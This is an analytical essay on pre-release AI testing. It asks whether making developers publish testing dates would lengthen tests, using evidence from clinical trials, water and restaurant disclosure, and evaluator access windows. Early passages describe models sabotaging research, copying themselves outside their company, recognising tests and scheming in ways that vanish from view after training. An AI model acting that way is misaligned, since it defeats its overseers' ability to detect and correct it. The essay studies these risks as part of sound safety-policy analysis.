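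METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made this argument before the current models existed. It compares pre-release testing to car crash tests, which work because the main risk is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while still inside the company. Someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals of its own, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself outside the company. A test run after internal use has begun cannot prevent harm that has already happened.

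Companies also use their best models before the public can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which Hobbhahn co-wrote, predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that build them. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, has since quantified this for Anthropic using a METR chart. From late February to late September 2026, the best model available to most of its employees was ahead of the best public one by an average of about five points on a capability index. In July 2026, an incident during OpenAI's internal testing affected an outside company before any release.

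Pre-release tests may also come too late to find the problems they are meant to catch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the main limits of testing the final checkpoint. Another Apollo post, *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, makes a related argument about scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. While a model is learning to scheme, it will probably write down some of its reasoning, because the skill is new and difficult. Later it may scheme without writing anything revealing, or training may remove the visible signs but leave the goal. Testers who have only the final checkpoint could then find nothing.

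The post estimates a roughly 50 per cent or greater chance that scheming will be detectable during training but much harder to detect afterwards. This is a personal estimate, and Apollo itself intends to offer assessments of training runs. A stronger argument for testing during training is that outside testers can study checkpoints while training continues, so their work need not delay the release, whereas each day spent testing the final checkpoint can.

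METR itself grants that pre-release testing can prevent many harms, such as outsiders using a model for cybercrime or to learn about weapons of mass destruction, and calls it probably necessary though not sufficient. Release is when millions of strangers get the model, so it remains the right deadline for testing the risk of public misuse. It is too late for testing the risks of theft, sabotage or misuse by staff, which can happen earlier.

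A disclosure can include the date when staff first used the model for anything except testing. If Calder's engineers had been writing code with Heron 2 since 20 January, three weeks before its first test, the completed form would not show that gap, but adding this date would. The disclosure would also have to include the dates of tests run after launch. UK AISI suggests testing when a model in training outperforms the previous best, when a released model gains new tools, and when outside research lets users get more out of it.

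Others would restrict internal use directly. Under annawang's proposal, staff would have to wait a minimum time before using a new checkpoint, except in emergencies. Brinton would allow companies to use only publicly released models for their own research. Release would then largely be the right deadline again for evaluating risks from research use, though a model could still be stolen from the day it existed.

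Adding a date to the disclosure form doesn't help with a model that is never launched, because only a launch triggers disclosure. Embedded evaluators might fill that gap. Frontier companies committed in September 2026 to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Evaluators with that access could record when staff began using a model and when anyone first tested it, but they may not be free to publish those dates. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may describe the conditions of Apollo's own work, which may not include the dates of OpenAI's tests.

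## Why publishing testing times might, or might not, make developers test for longer

A disclosure rule does not require developers to test for longer, but supporters expect it to lead to longer tests because of how other people would react to the dates. In their account, a developer discloses a short testing period, somebody notices and has some way to penalize the developer, and the developer foresees this when it sets its next launch date. If any of these steps fails, the dates may still inform the public, but the tests will be as short as before.

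Publishing testing times can make developers test for longer only by changing what they expect to happen after a launch, because a scandal over a short test comes too late to lengthen that test.

### Who could react to a date

A business customer such as a bank could wait a month before adopting a model that its developer had tested for four days, or write a testing period into its contract. Governments are large customers too, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recommends that they buy only from suppliers that say publicly who can stop a release and who outside the company checks it. But most customers have little reason of their own to care about tests for severe harm. A firm that buys a coding model would suffer almost none of the harm if a stranger used the same model to make a pathogen.

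Investors have more at stake, but they could favor either longer or shorter testing. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI days after it filed confidentially for an IPO (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). An investor could take a string of short tests as a sign of future lawsuits and pay less for the shares. But the same investor profits from early launches, and Rosenbacke and colleagues think financial markets have priced in speed and ignored risk.

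The Financial Times needed eight sources to report in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing to days. With published dates, a reporter could write that story in an afternoon. But a leak is more newsworthy than a mandatory disclosure, and few editors would keep running stories about short tests.

Regulators can use published testing dates even where no law sets a minimum testing time, because a short test can make a company's safety claims misleading. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over safety claims that they consider unfounded. They also accuse it of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Published dates would be firmer evidence for this accusation than the accounts of former staff, and regulators could get them without a subpoena. The California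 Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

Private plaintiffs are already arguing about testing times in court. Kristie Carrier's daughter killed herself in July 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o, and Carrier has sued OpenAI for negligence and for selling a defective product. Her complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week, compared with more than six months for GPT-4. The complaint relies on press reports. It quotes a tester calling the cut in GPT-4o's testing "reckless", but the quotation seems to come from a story about newer models. According to miclchen, outside testers started on GPT-4o about ten weeks before its launch. Both figures could be right if the single week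 refers to tests of the final version. A disclosure form with testing dates would have settled this, perhaps in OpenAI's favour.

A plaintiff would be unlikely to win such a case with a date alone, because they would probably have to show that a longer test would have found the fault. Carrier's lawyers cite someone involved in testing GPT-4, who said that testers discovered some dangerous abilities only after two months. But the method may matter more than the time. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, on an earlier case, points out that OpenAI seems to have tested GPT-5's safety almost entirely with single prompts, although users are most vulnerable in long conversations. Running single-prompt tests for more days would not have shown how the model behaves in those conversations.

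Campaign groups can also sue, as Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs have done. A court order to change its testing could cost a company more than a fine would.

Staff already know when tests are short, but publication would give them a new argument before the launch, since they could warn a manager how "four days" will look on the form. Some already object to the pace. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in October 2026 that the sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blames the company's culture rather than the lack of a rule, which is a reason to expect less from a new rule. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

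Developers that test for longer could advertise this, but agreeing with rivals to test for longer would be legally risky. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes an antitrust suit over an alleged deal of roughly this kind. A company that publishes its testing dates because the law requires it, and then decides alone how long to test, has not made such an agreement.

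### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a developer can test a model for 20 business days or launch it after 10. It gains b for each day it saves, partly from earlier sales and partly because, as Charnock and colleagues note, short evaluations tie up fewer of its own staff. With probability p, the short test draws a reaction that costs the developer s. Cutting d days therefore gains bd and costs ps on average, and the developer runs the full test if

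ps > bd.

All the following numbers are invented. Let s be $100 million and d be 10 days. The chance of a costly reaction is 5 per cent without publication and 30 per cent with it. The 30 per cent is the product of a 60 per cent chance that someone with influence notices and a 50 per cent chance that this person then acts.

| Value of a day (b) | Gain from cutting 10 days | Expected loss, dates secret | Expected loss, dates published | What the developer does |
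|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 million | $3 million | $5 million | $30 million | Tests in full either way |
| $2 million | $20 million | $5 million | $30 million | Tests in full only if it must publish |
| $4 million | $40 million | $5 million | $30 million | Cuts the test either way |

Publishing testing times changes the developer's decision only if a day is worth between $0.5 million and $3 million. If a day is worth more than $10 million, the developer would cut the test even if it were certain of a reaction.

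The size of s matters as much as publicity. Even if SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million applied to short tests, and the state caught every one, the fine would deter a developer from cutting ten days of testing only if each day saved was worth less than $100,000. For a frontier developer, almost all of s has to come from lost customers, a lower share price or large lawsuits.

Real developers can also choose something between 10 and 20 days, and a deeper cut is more likely to cause trouble. Suppose that the chance of a reaction grows with the square of the days cut, so that p = ad². The developer then gains most by cutting

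d = b/(2as)

days. With a = 0.001 and a day worth $2 million, it cuts 10 days. If publication doubles a, it cuts only 5. But if competition then doubles the value of a day to $4 million, it goes back to cutting 10. A rule could work in its first year and seem to fail in its third, although nobody had broken it and tests would have been shorter still without it.

There are signs that b is large and growing. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, and a company with such commitments needs revenue soon. Some days are also worth far more than others. Carrier's lawyers allege that Sam Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024 because Google planned to present Gemini the next day. If that is true, one day mattered more to OpenAI than the weeks on either side of it, and a modest risk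 of bad press in the following month would hardly have changed the decision.

Longer testing may let a developer catch a fault before it causes an expensive incident, whether or not testing times are published. The model leaves out this benefit, so developers that take it seriously will test for longer than the table implies.

### Why developers do not already publish the dates

Economists have a well-known argument that no mandate should be necessary. Suppose four developers have tested for 20, 15, 10 and 5 days, and none publishes its figure. Customers who know these figures, but not which developer each belongs to, expect an average of 12.5 days from every developer. The developer with 20 days therefore gains by publishing. Customers then expect an average of 10 days from the other three, so the developer with 15 publishes too. The one with 10 publishes next for the same reason, and customers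 can infer that the last developer tested for 5 days.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the unravelling result in 1981. In Milgrom's working paper *Good News and Bad News* (1979), buyers expect that whatever a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product. If buyers of AI models thought this way, every developer except the worst would already publish its testing times. In practice, disclosure is patchy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to publish the "scope of testing performed" for major launches, which does not mention dates or duration.

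*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the result, and several of them look wrong for AI testing. One is that buyers are willing to pay for any improvement in quality, but much of the benefit of testing for severe harm goes to people who never buy the model. Another is that quality lies on a single scale, but the number of days spent testing is only a rough guide to how good the test was. A third is that buyers know the range of quality on offer, but hardly anyone knows how long testing normally takes.

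Buyers must also be suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports laboratory experiments in which people with information disclosed it less often than theory predicts, because the people they were dealing with were not suspicious enough of silence.

Two further obstacles to disclosure in Dranove and Jin's review apply even to developers that test well. A seller with a good result may fear that people will expect it to publish the next one too, which could be worse. For example, METR had up to 20 business days with GPT-5 and at most 11 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a company that had advertised the first number would have had to explain the second. Disclosure can also put buyers off a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why even the makers of less harmful cigarettes did not disclose long-term harm. Similarly, a developer that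 advertises six weeks of biological-weapons testing reminds customers of the risk that its model could help someone make such weapons.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that market pressure does not lead every firm to disclose when a silent firm may not know how risky its product is. A developer may well not know how dangerous its model is, but it does know when it ran its tests, so it cannot plead ignorance about dates. Silence about dates ought therefore to look worse than silence about risks, yet developers still withhold them without consequence.

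These failures support a mandate, because the market is not producing the information by itself. They also weaken the case that a mandate would lengthen tests. If customers don't punish a developer for disclosing nothing, they may not punish it for disclosing that it tested for six days. The best reply is that a published figure is easier to use than a missing one. A journalist can compare two figures, and a lawyer can ask an executive to defend one under oath. Regulators, courts and the press are therefore more likely than customers to press developers to test for longer.

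Mandates can also be wasteful. Dranove and Jin cite a proof that if sellers withhold information only because disclosure is expensive, forcing them to disclose costs society more than it gains. This is a weak objection to publishing dates, because developers already have them and publishing them would cost little.

### Short tests could come to look normal

Publication might weaken the pressure to test for longer by showing how short tests usually are. If the first 20 disclosures under a new rule listed tests of five to ten days, a reader who would have found six days alarming might conclude that it is standard. Developers could also argue in court that it is standard. These effects would lower p in the model.

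Supporters can answer that short tests are already normal among the people who run them, and that outsiders can't object to a norm they don't know about. Lawmakers could also use a public record of testing times to see whether they were falling, which they can't do with the scattered figures available now. These are good reasons to publish, but they are reasons to expect longer tests only if readers can judge the dates against something other than what competitors do.

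Rivals would be among the most careful readers of published testing times, and they might learn how little testing they can do without provoking a reaction. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of a reaction to a short test is equally likely to be 30 per cent or 5 per cent, which gives an estimate of 17.5 per cent. With s still at $100 million, its expected loss from cutting ten days is $17.5 million. If a day is worth $1.5 million, the cut would gain only $15 million, so the developer runs the full test. Then five competitors publish short tests and suffer nothing. If the chance were really 30 per cent, that would happen only about one time in six, so the developer should lower its estimate to about 9.5 per cent. Its expected loss is now about $9.5 million, which is less than the gain, so it cuts the test.

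Developers also learn in the other direction, and faster. If the first competitor to publish a short test had lost a major contract over it, the same developer should have raised its estimate to about 26 per cent. The consequences of the first few short tests under a new rule would therefore matter a great deal, and a regulator that planned to spend the first year just helping companies with the paperwork might be making a mistake.

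Developers also learn about each other's testing from staff who change jobs, so secrecy doesn't fully prevent this kind of copying and mostly keeps the information from people who don't work for developers.

### Developers could drop outside testing

The objection with the strongest theoretical support is that mandatory disclosure could lead developers to avoid outside testing, which is largely voluntary in the United States. A developer that has to publish that METR had only five days with a model might prefer not to invite METR at all.

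In Polinsky and Shavell's model of a similar problem, a firm can pay to find out how much harm its product is likely to do. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can announce favourable findings and withhold unfavourable ones. Mandatory disclosure makes it reveal both, so the information is worth less to it and fewer firms investigate.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A study costs $5 million and is equally likely to bring good or bad news. Good news adds $20 million to profits, and bad news, if published, reduces them by $16 million. Under voluntary disclosure, a silent firm loses $4 million whether or not it did the study, because buyers are a little suspicious. Doing the study gives the firm an even chance of gaining $20 million instead of losing $4 million. That is worth $12 million on average, which is more than the study costs, so the firm goes ahead. Under mandatory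 disclosure, a firm that does no study loses nothing, because buyers know that it has nothing to hide. Doing the study would gain it only $2 million on average, which is less than the cost, so the firm skips the study and the public gets no information.

The argument applies only partly to testing dates. The firms in the model have to publish what they found, whereas a rule on dates makes developers publish when and for how long they tested. Another week of testing can't make the published duration look worse. A developer gains from dropping an outside evaluator only if "no outside testing" looks better on the form than "five days", which would happen if the form left out evaluators who were never invited. The form can prevent this by requiring developers to write "none" if they had no outside testing, since most readers would surely think worse of "none" than of "five days".

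That line won't remove the problem entirely. An evaluator given five days may complain publicly that it had too little time, as METR did over o3, and a company might prefer reporting "none" to facing such a complaint. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would not discourage firms from investigating if the government could fully control how much they investigate. The EU code partly does this by requiring signatories to use outside evaluators for most new models. California has no such requirement, so the risk that companies will stop using outside evaluators is greater there.

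### Adding a benchmark or a duty to explain

A rule that requires only dates leaves readers to decide what counts as short. Specialists can do this, but a pension fund or a local newspaper probably can't. Publishing a benchmark next to the dates, such as the EU code's example of 20 business days, would let anyone spot a shortfall. It would also address much of the worry that short tests will become normal, because if every company tested for six days, they would all still be 14 days short of the benchmark. In the first model, if the benchmark raised the chance of a reaction from 30 to 45 per cent, developers would run the full test as long as a day was worth less than $4.5 million, up from $3 million.

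However, companies may aim for the benchmark itself, an effect that Brundage and colleagues call Goodhart's law. Dranove and Jin describe a related danger, that firms forced to disclose one aspect of quality will improve that aspect and cut back on others. A developer could keep testers' access at 20 days but halve the number of testers. A benchmark would also make a quick, sensible test of a small update look negligent.

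A duty to explain deals better with small updates, because the developer may test for less time than the benchmark if it publishes its reason. Calder Labs, the invented company behind Heron 2, might write: "We tested Heron 2.1 for six days because it differs from Heron 2 only in its tone. It has the same safeguards and scored within one point of Heron 2 on all three biology tests." An expert could check most of that, but could not check a statement such as "We consider six days appropriate for this release." The rule should therefore require the developer to name the earlier model it relies on and the tests it left out.

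Some theory supports putting the heavier duty on developers that fall short. *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, by Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue, finds that the efficient policy makes firms disclose bad news below a threshold and lets them volunteer good news. Applied literally, this policy would require only developers that test for less than 20 days to publish anything. That would be too narrow for testing times, since readers need the longer tests for comparison and a long test isn't always good news. Requiring dates from everyone and reasons only for shortfalls would still put the heavier duty on developers that fall short.

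Rosenbacke and colleagues propose instead that developers publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Developers would also state in advance which reviews they must complete before taking the next step, such as a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the comparison of the two times as a safety score, because a review can be "long and inadequate, or short and excellent". They are more concerned about "review debt", the unresolved questions that a developer carries from one model into the next.

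Measuring a developer against its own list avoids much of the problem with counting days, since a team with better software can finish early without being faulted for it. But the developer could write a short list, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent body to define a complete review. At first they ask only for publication, because a binding limit on one company would disadvantage it against the others. They also say that the theories behind their proposal do not establish that it will work.

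Having to explain a decision puts little pressure on a developer unless someone can act on a bad explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, which is having to explain a decision, from accountability, which also requires that a poor explanation can have consequences. A regulator could impose consequences by ordering further tests or publishing its own view of the developer's reasons.

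If developers gain more from a day's lead over competitors than they would lose from any likely reaction to a short test, they will publish the testing time, explain it and launch anyway. Legislators who think this is already true of the frontier companies should argue for a minimum testing period or much larger penalties.

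## What mandatory disclosure has achieved in other fields and in AI so far

No law has yet made AI developers publish when they tested a model, so nobody can measure directly whether such a rule leads to longer tests. The best available evidence comes from older disclosure rules in medicine, water supply and restaurants. Some of these rules seem to have changed behaviour a good deal, but others did little because nobody enforced them. Researchers now dispute one of the most famous successes.

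### Clinical trials

American law on clinical trials is the closest parallel because it makes sponsors (the companies, universities and agencies responsible for trials) publish dates. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* gives the two main deadlines. A sponsor must register a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and must post summary results there within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers last measure the trial's main outcome.

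Congress passed the law in 2007, but people disagreed for years about which trials it covered, and clearer rules took effect only in 2017. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked the whole register in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials with results due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9 per cent), and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8 per cent). The on-time share had stopped rising in July 2018. US government trials had the lowest share, at 31.4 per cent.

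After adjusting for other features of the trials, DeVito and colleagues found that a company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of a sponsor outside industry and government, such as a university. The sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since frontier developers are large companies with many lawyers. But companies' overdue trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported, so some of the failure to report may have been deliberate.

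The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial, so a year's delay could cost over $3.6 million, well above SB 53's maximum for a single violation. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the agency could have collected more than $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fines. An FDA official told them that the agency wanted voluntary compliance.

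In March 2026 the FDA was still asking for voluntary compliance. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, after calculating that 29.6 per cent of the studies highly likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. The figure in 2019 was about 36 per cent, so reporting may have improved a little, though the two counts define the covered trials differently. In October the agency went further and sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

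Europe has a similar problem. Pkhakadze (2026) reports in *Key Finding* that sponsors there post only 48 per cent of results by the legal deadline, and that the European Medicines Agency is moving to enforce the rules.

The dates were still useful because they let outsiders see which sponsors were late. DeVito and colleagues built a website that names every overdue trial and updates daily. They could do this because sponsors enter the dates in fixed fields that software can read. Sponsors are also legally responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so a sponsor that appears late only because it entered the wrong completion date still counts as late.

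The register does not make public whether a trial belongs to certain applications to the FDA. In some cases that fact decides whether the law applies, so DeVito and colleagues had to leave those trials out. An AI rule could easily repeat this gap. If the rule were based on computing power and developers could keep that figure secret, outsiders would have the same difficulty telling whether it applied to a model.

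Posting results on time doesn't make them accurate. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the register and the published article in 74 per cent of the late-stage trials it examined, all of which had results in leading journals. That figure does not show which version was wrong, or whether the difference mattered to patients.

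### Drinking water

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to produce a yearly customer report listing any violations of drinking-water standards. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger ones, which had to mail the report to every customer, cut their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent.

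Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, then extended the work to more than 46,000 suppliers across the country. A supplier's duties depend on how many people it serves. Those serving up to 500 only have to provide the report on request, larger ones must publish it in a newspaper, and those serving 10,000 or more must mail it. The researchers matched suppliers that were subject to a stricter duty with similar ones that were not, and compared how violations in each group changed after the rule began. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed equally for both groups, such as a national improvement in equipment.

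One study found that disclosure cut violations of health standards by around 33 per cent, and that the effect lasted for at least four years. How a report reached customers mattered less than whether there was one.

This is the best evidence for a disclosure rule. It is a little surprising, because nearly all suppliers are local monopolies and customers had almost no way to punish a bad one. The effect also did not vary with customers' income or politics, although it probably would have if public complaints had caused it. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that suppliers learned about their own problems by measuring and reporting them, but they had no data to test this.

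If they are right, disclosure can work without outside reaction. A developer filling in a form might notice, for example, that nobody had tested its final checkpoint for biological risks. The effect would probably be smaller than for water, since a frontier developer already knows far more about its tests than a small-town water company knew about its pipes. A more basic difference is that water suppliers had to report breaches of a legal standard, so they knew what to fix, whereas no American law sets how long a developer must test.

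Some of the reported improvement may also not have been real. Earlier research had found suppliers in Massachusetts taking extra samples to lower the share that tested positive and so avoid a violation. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because the records were on paper. They did check whether suppliers had killed microbes by using more disinfectant, which creates more by-products that may cause cancer, and found no evidence of it. An AI developer could do something similar to taking extra samples by filling a long testing period with easy tests.

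### Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade at the door. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 per cent, and the result became a standard example of successful disclosure.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reanalyses the evidence with more data and concludes that the finding does not hold up. Southern California had been hit by the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before the grades were introduced, so illness was already unusually high there and was likely to fall anyway. The same analysis found the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

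Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply. They found a pronounced fall in foodborne illness in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but conceded that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. Their critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the original data began in 1995 and so missed the outbreak's peak in 1994. Adding two earlier years made the effect disappear.

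The critics have the stronger case, but they have not shown that grades are useless. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho and colleagues explained that a few outbreaks cause the vast majority of hospital admissions. Admissions therefore vary so much that a sound analysis could miss even a large benefit from grades.

Report cards for heart surgeons seem to have done harm. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations in the early 1990s. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere. They found that surgeons and hospitals had shifted towards healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. Surgeons who avoid difficult patients can improve their published figures without operating better. AI developers could similarly avoid tests or evaluators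 likely to make them look bad.

### Conditions for success

Disclosure works better when at least one reader has power over whoever is disclosing. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) covers only trials that companies used to win approval for psychiatric and neurological drugs. Before the 2007 law applied, companies had posted results for 10 of 101 such trials. Afterwards they posted them for all 41, mostly within 30 days of the drug's approval. Many of the trials that DeVito and colleagues counted as late had no approval depending on them. The companies in the smaller study needed approval from the FDA, which also enforced the disclosure rule, and this probably made them more likely to comply.

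No American agency has that kind of power over AI model launches. The EU's AI Office comes closer because it can restrict or recall a model, but it does not approve launches.

Disclosed figures must also be comparable across disclosers. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, focusing on San Diego and New York. According to a summary by the Transparency Policy Project (2015), he found that grades in San Diego had become inflated and that inspectors in New York scored inconsistently. Diners can't use grades to choose between restaurants if nearly all of them have an A. Readers would likewise be unable to compare testing times if one developer counted the whole period in which testers had access to a model and another counted only the time they spent working.

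Finally, failing to disclose has to carry a penalty. Universities rarely post trial results when no law requires it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers trials that almost all fell outside the American law, and the universities had posted no results on the registry for about 90 per cent of them. British universities differ from American drug companies in many ways, so the law does not explain the whole gap, but the comparison suggests that even a weakly enforced duty produces more reporting than good intentions do. The FDA's record suggests that the chance of a penalty matters more than its size, since sponsors ignored potential fines of millions of dollars when the agency never imposed one.

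### Whether criticism changed OpenAI's and Google's releases

In AI, the pressure to disclose came first from critics, and it seems to have had a modest effect.

Google published a much fuller model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro within two weeks of the first one. Criticism may have sped this up, though Google had already promised a report. PauseAI UK says Google gave a later Gemini model to the AI Security Institute before deployment. That would be a real change, but the group has an interest in showing that its campaign worked.

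OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub a month after refusing to write a system card for GPT-4.1, and it had the cards for its main 2026 releases ready on time. This is weak evidence that criticism changed its habits. OpenAI had already published o3's card on launch day, in the same week that it refused to write one for GPT-4.1, and by 2026 California law required a report at launch.

Criticism has done little to change what companies disclose about testing times. Google's public answers to the lawmakers did not include the exact timelines they had asked for. A year after the first complaints, OpenAI still gave a date for only one of the five outside evaluations of GPT-5.5 for severe risks.

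### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tracked disclosure more systematically since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company a point for each of 100 kinds of information that it publishes. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to about 41 in 2025. The scores of five large developers moved as follows:

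| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

The rise in transparency scores in 2024 was probably largely real. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 questions as the first edition, only six months later. But the researchers now asked companies to submit reports, instead of searching for public information themselves as they had in 2023. Companies used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 questions each.

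The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote most of the test. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and some of the revised ones were stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that the index covered four companies for the first time, and all four scored in the bottom half. The number of companies willing to submit a report also fell from 14 to seven. Anthropic was among those that did not, so the researchers compiled its report themselves, which tends to produce lower scores.

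Even so, new questions can't explain all of the changes. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but declined to in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. Companies can evidently withdraw voluntary disclosures easily, which is a good argument for a legal duty to disclose.

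One of the index's questions is how long the company took to train the model, but none is about how long anyone tested it. The closest is whether the company evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results at the same time. Only four of the 13 companies got that point: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

The 2025 scores also cannot show whether the new laws work. Companies that had signed the EU code scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that had not, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign. Wan and colleagues believe the code had little effect on the scores, since it appeared midway through their work and carried no penalties yet. One of the index's leaders helped write the code, so he had no reason to play down its effect. Wan and colleagues did notice that Google had added harmful manipulation, one of the code's four risks, to its safety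 framework. SB 53 took effect only after they had finished their work.

### Testing windows before and after the new rules

Outside evaluators' access windows are a more direct measure. If the EU code and SB 53 had led developers to allow more time, windows should have lengthened after July 2025 or January 2026. The fairest comparison is between windows that the same developer gave the same evaluator, because evaluators work differently. The table uses business days where the record allows, and most of its figures come from dates that miclchen compiled.

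| Evaluator and developer | Access began by 10 July 2025, when the code came out | Between the code and SB 53 | From 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, OpenAI | 5 (o1-preview), 5 (GPT-4.5), about 15 (o3), up to 20 (GPT-5) | At most 11 (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | Not published (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| METR, Anthropic | About a week of work (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | – | 10 (Mythos 5.1) |
| UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic | – | At most 5 (Sonnet 4.5), 6 (Opus 4.5) | 3 (Opus 4.6) |
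| US CAISI, Anthropic | – | One week (Opus 4.5) | One week (Opus 4.6) |

Testing periods did not generally get longer in these cases. METR's time with Anthropic's models seems to have increased, although the earlier figure measures how long most of the work took and the later one measures how long METR had access. The British institute's time fell by half between two models, and CAISI's did not change. The longest window, for GPT-5, opened on the day the EU published its code, so OpenAI must have arranged it beforehand, though drafts of the code were already public. Two months after the code was published, Anthropic described its arrangement with outside testers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

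Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires developers to publish how long they test their models. Nobody has tried such a rule, so it would be wrong to conclude that disclosure rules fail. A developer that cut its testing in February 2026 had no more reason to expect a public reaction than it had a year earlier.

The sample is also far too small. METR had four windows with OpenAI from before the code and has published one since. Suppose the rules had no effect and the lengths varied at random. The newest window would still have a one in five chance of being the longest of the five, so even a record would have proved little. If k new windows follow four old ones, the chance that all the new ones are longer than all the old ones is

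1 / C(4 + k, k),

where C(4 + k, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 4 + k. This is one in 15 for two new windows and one in 35 for three. METR would therefore need three record windows in a row before luck became an unlikely explanation, and even then a run of unusually novel models could have caused the change.

As in Los Angeles, the answer depends on where the comparison starts. METR's window for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about half as long as the one for GPT-5 but twice as long as the one for GPT-4.5. Because publication is voluntary, if a company gave an evaluator six weeks in 2026 and neither reported it, the table would not show the improvement.

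A mandatory rule would fix that last problem for future models, but researchers would still have nothing reliable to compare them with. Legislators could easily solve this by making developers file the same dates for every frontier model they released in the two years before the rule took effect. Most developers should still have the records. Researchers would still be limited by the number of developers, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas Baker and colleagues could compare thousands of water suppliers on either side of a threshold.
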